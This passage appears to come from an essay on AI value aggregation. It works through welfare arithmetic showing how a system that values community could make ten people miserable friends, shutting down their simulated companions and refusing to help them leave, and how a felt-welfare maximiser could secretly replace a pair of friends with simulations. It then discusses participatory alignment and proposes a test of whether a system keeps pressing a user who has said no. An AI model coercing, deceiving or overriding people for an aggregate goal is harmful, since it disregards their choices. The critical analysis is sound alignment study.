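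A more serious objection is that a system that values community might sacrifice people to it. Ten people who live contentedly on their own, each with felt welfare of 10, have a total of 100. If every mutual friendship adds 4, as in the last row of the table, making them all friends would add 180, because ten people form 45 pairs. A system using that rule would prefer a commune in which everyone was friends but miserable, with felt welfare of −7 each, because the total would be 180 − 70 = 110.

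Counting contact once per person is safer. With a bonus of 3 for each of these ten people, the total bonus is at most 30, so the system would never choose to make them more than 3 units worse off on average.

A system could get people to become friends without forcing them, so it doesn't help defenders of community to reply that nobody can force people to be friends. The system could shut down people's simulated companions and refuse to help anyone move away, and people with nobody else to talk to often do become friends.

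Aiming at felt welfare alone is dangerous too. If Ann and Ben were already friends, a system with that aim would have a reason to secretly replace each of them with a simulation, because total felt welfare would rise from 18 to 20. We need a separate reason not to impose goods on people, whichever goods we add up.

The danger grows when designers think they know better than the people they serve. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", argues that AI should not follow aggregated human preferences, because even coherent and locally legitimate ones often lead societies towards dysfunction and collapse. That may be true of some preferences, but somebody has to decide which ones are flaws. A designer who thought solitude was a flaw could use the same argument to justify breaking up the ten households.

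Laukkonen and colleagues recognise this risk and propose that users and communities choose what a system should help them pursue. Ann could ask an assistant to remind her to call her friends, and Ben could tell his to do only what he asks. They also want many centres of oversight, so that no single institution decides what a good life is. But a community might choose a goal that some of its members reject. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes a proposal with the same problem, which would let individuals adjust a system as they like within limits set by community rules. Metz's rights for individuals would help, because they limit what a community may do to a member for the sake of the whole.

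Developers have tried part of this approach in collective constitutional AI, a method in which members of the public help choose the principles a model learns to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard such methods as a step in the right direction, but note that they suit only a particular type of system. Public involvement also doesn't guarantee protection for someone whose wishes are unusual. To test this, researchers could give a system the goal of strengthening a community, introduce a user who says she is happy on her own, and count how often the system keeps pressing her to join after she says no.
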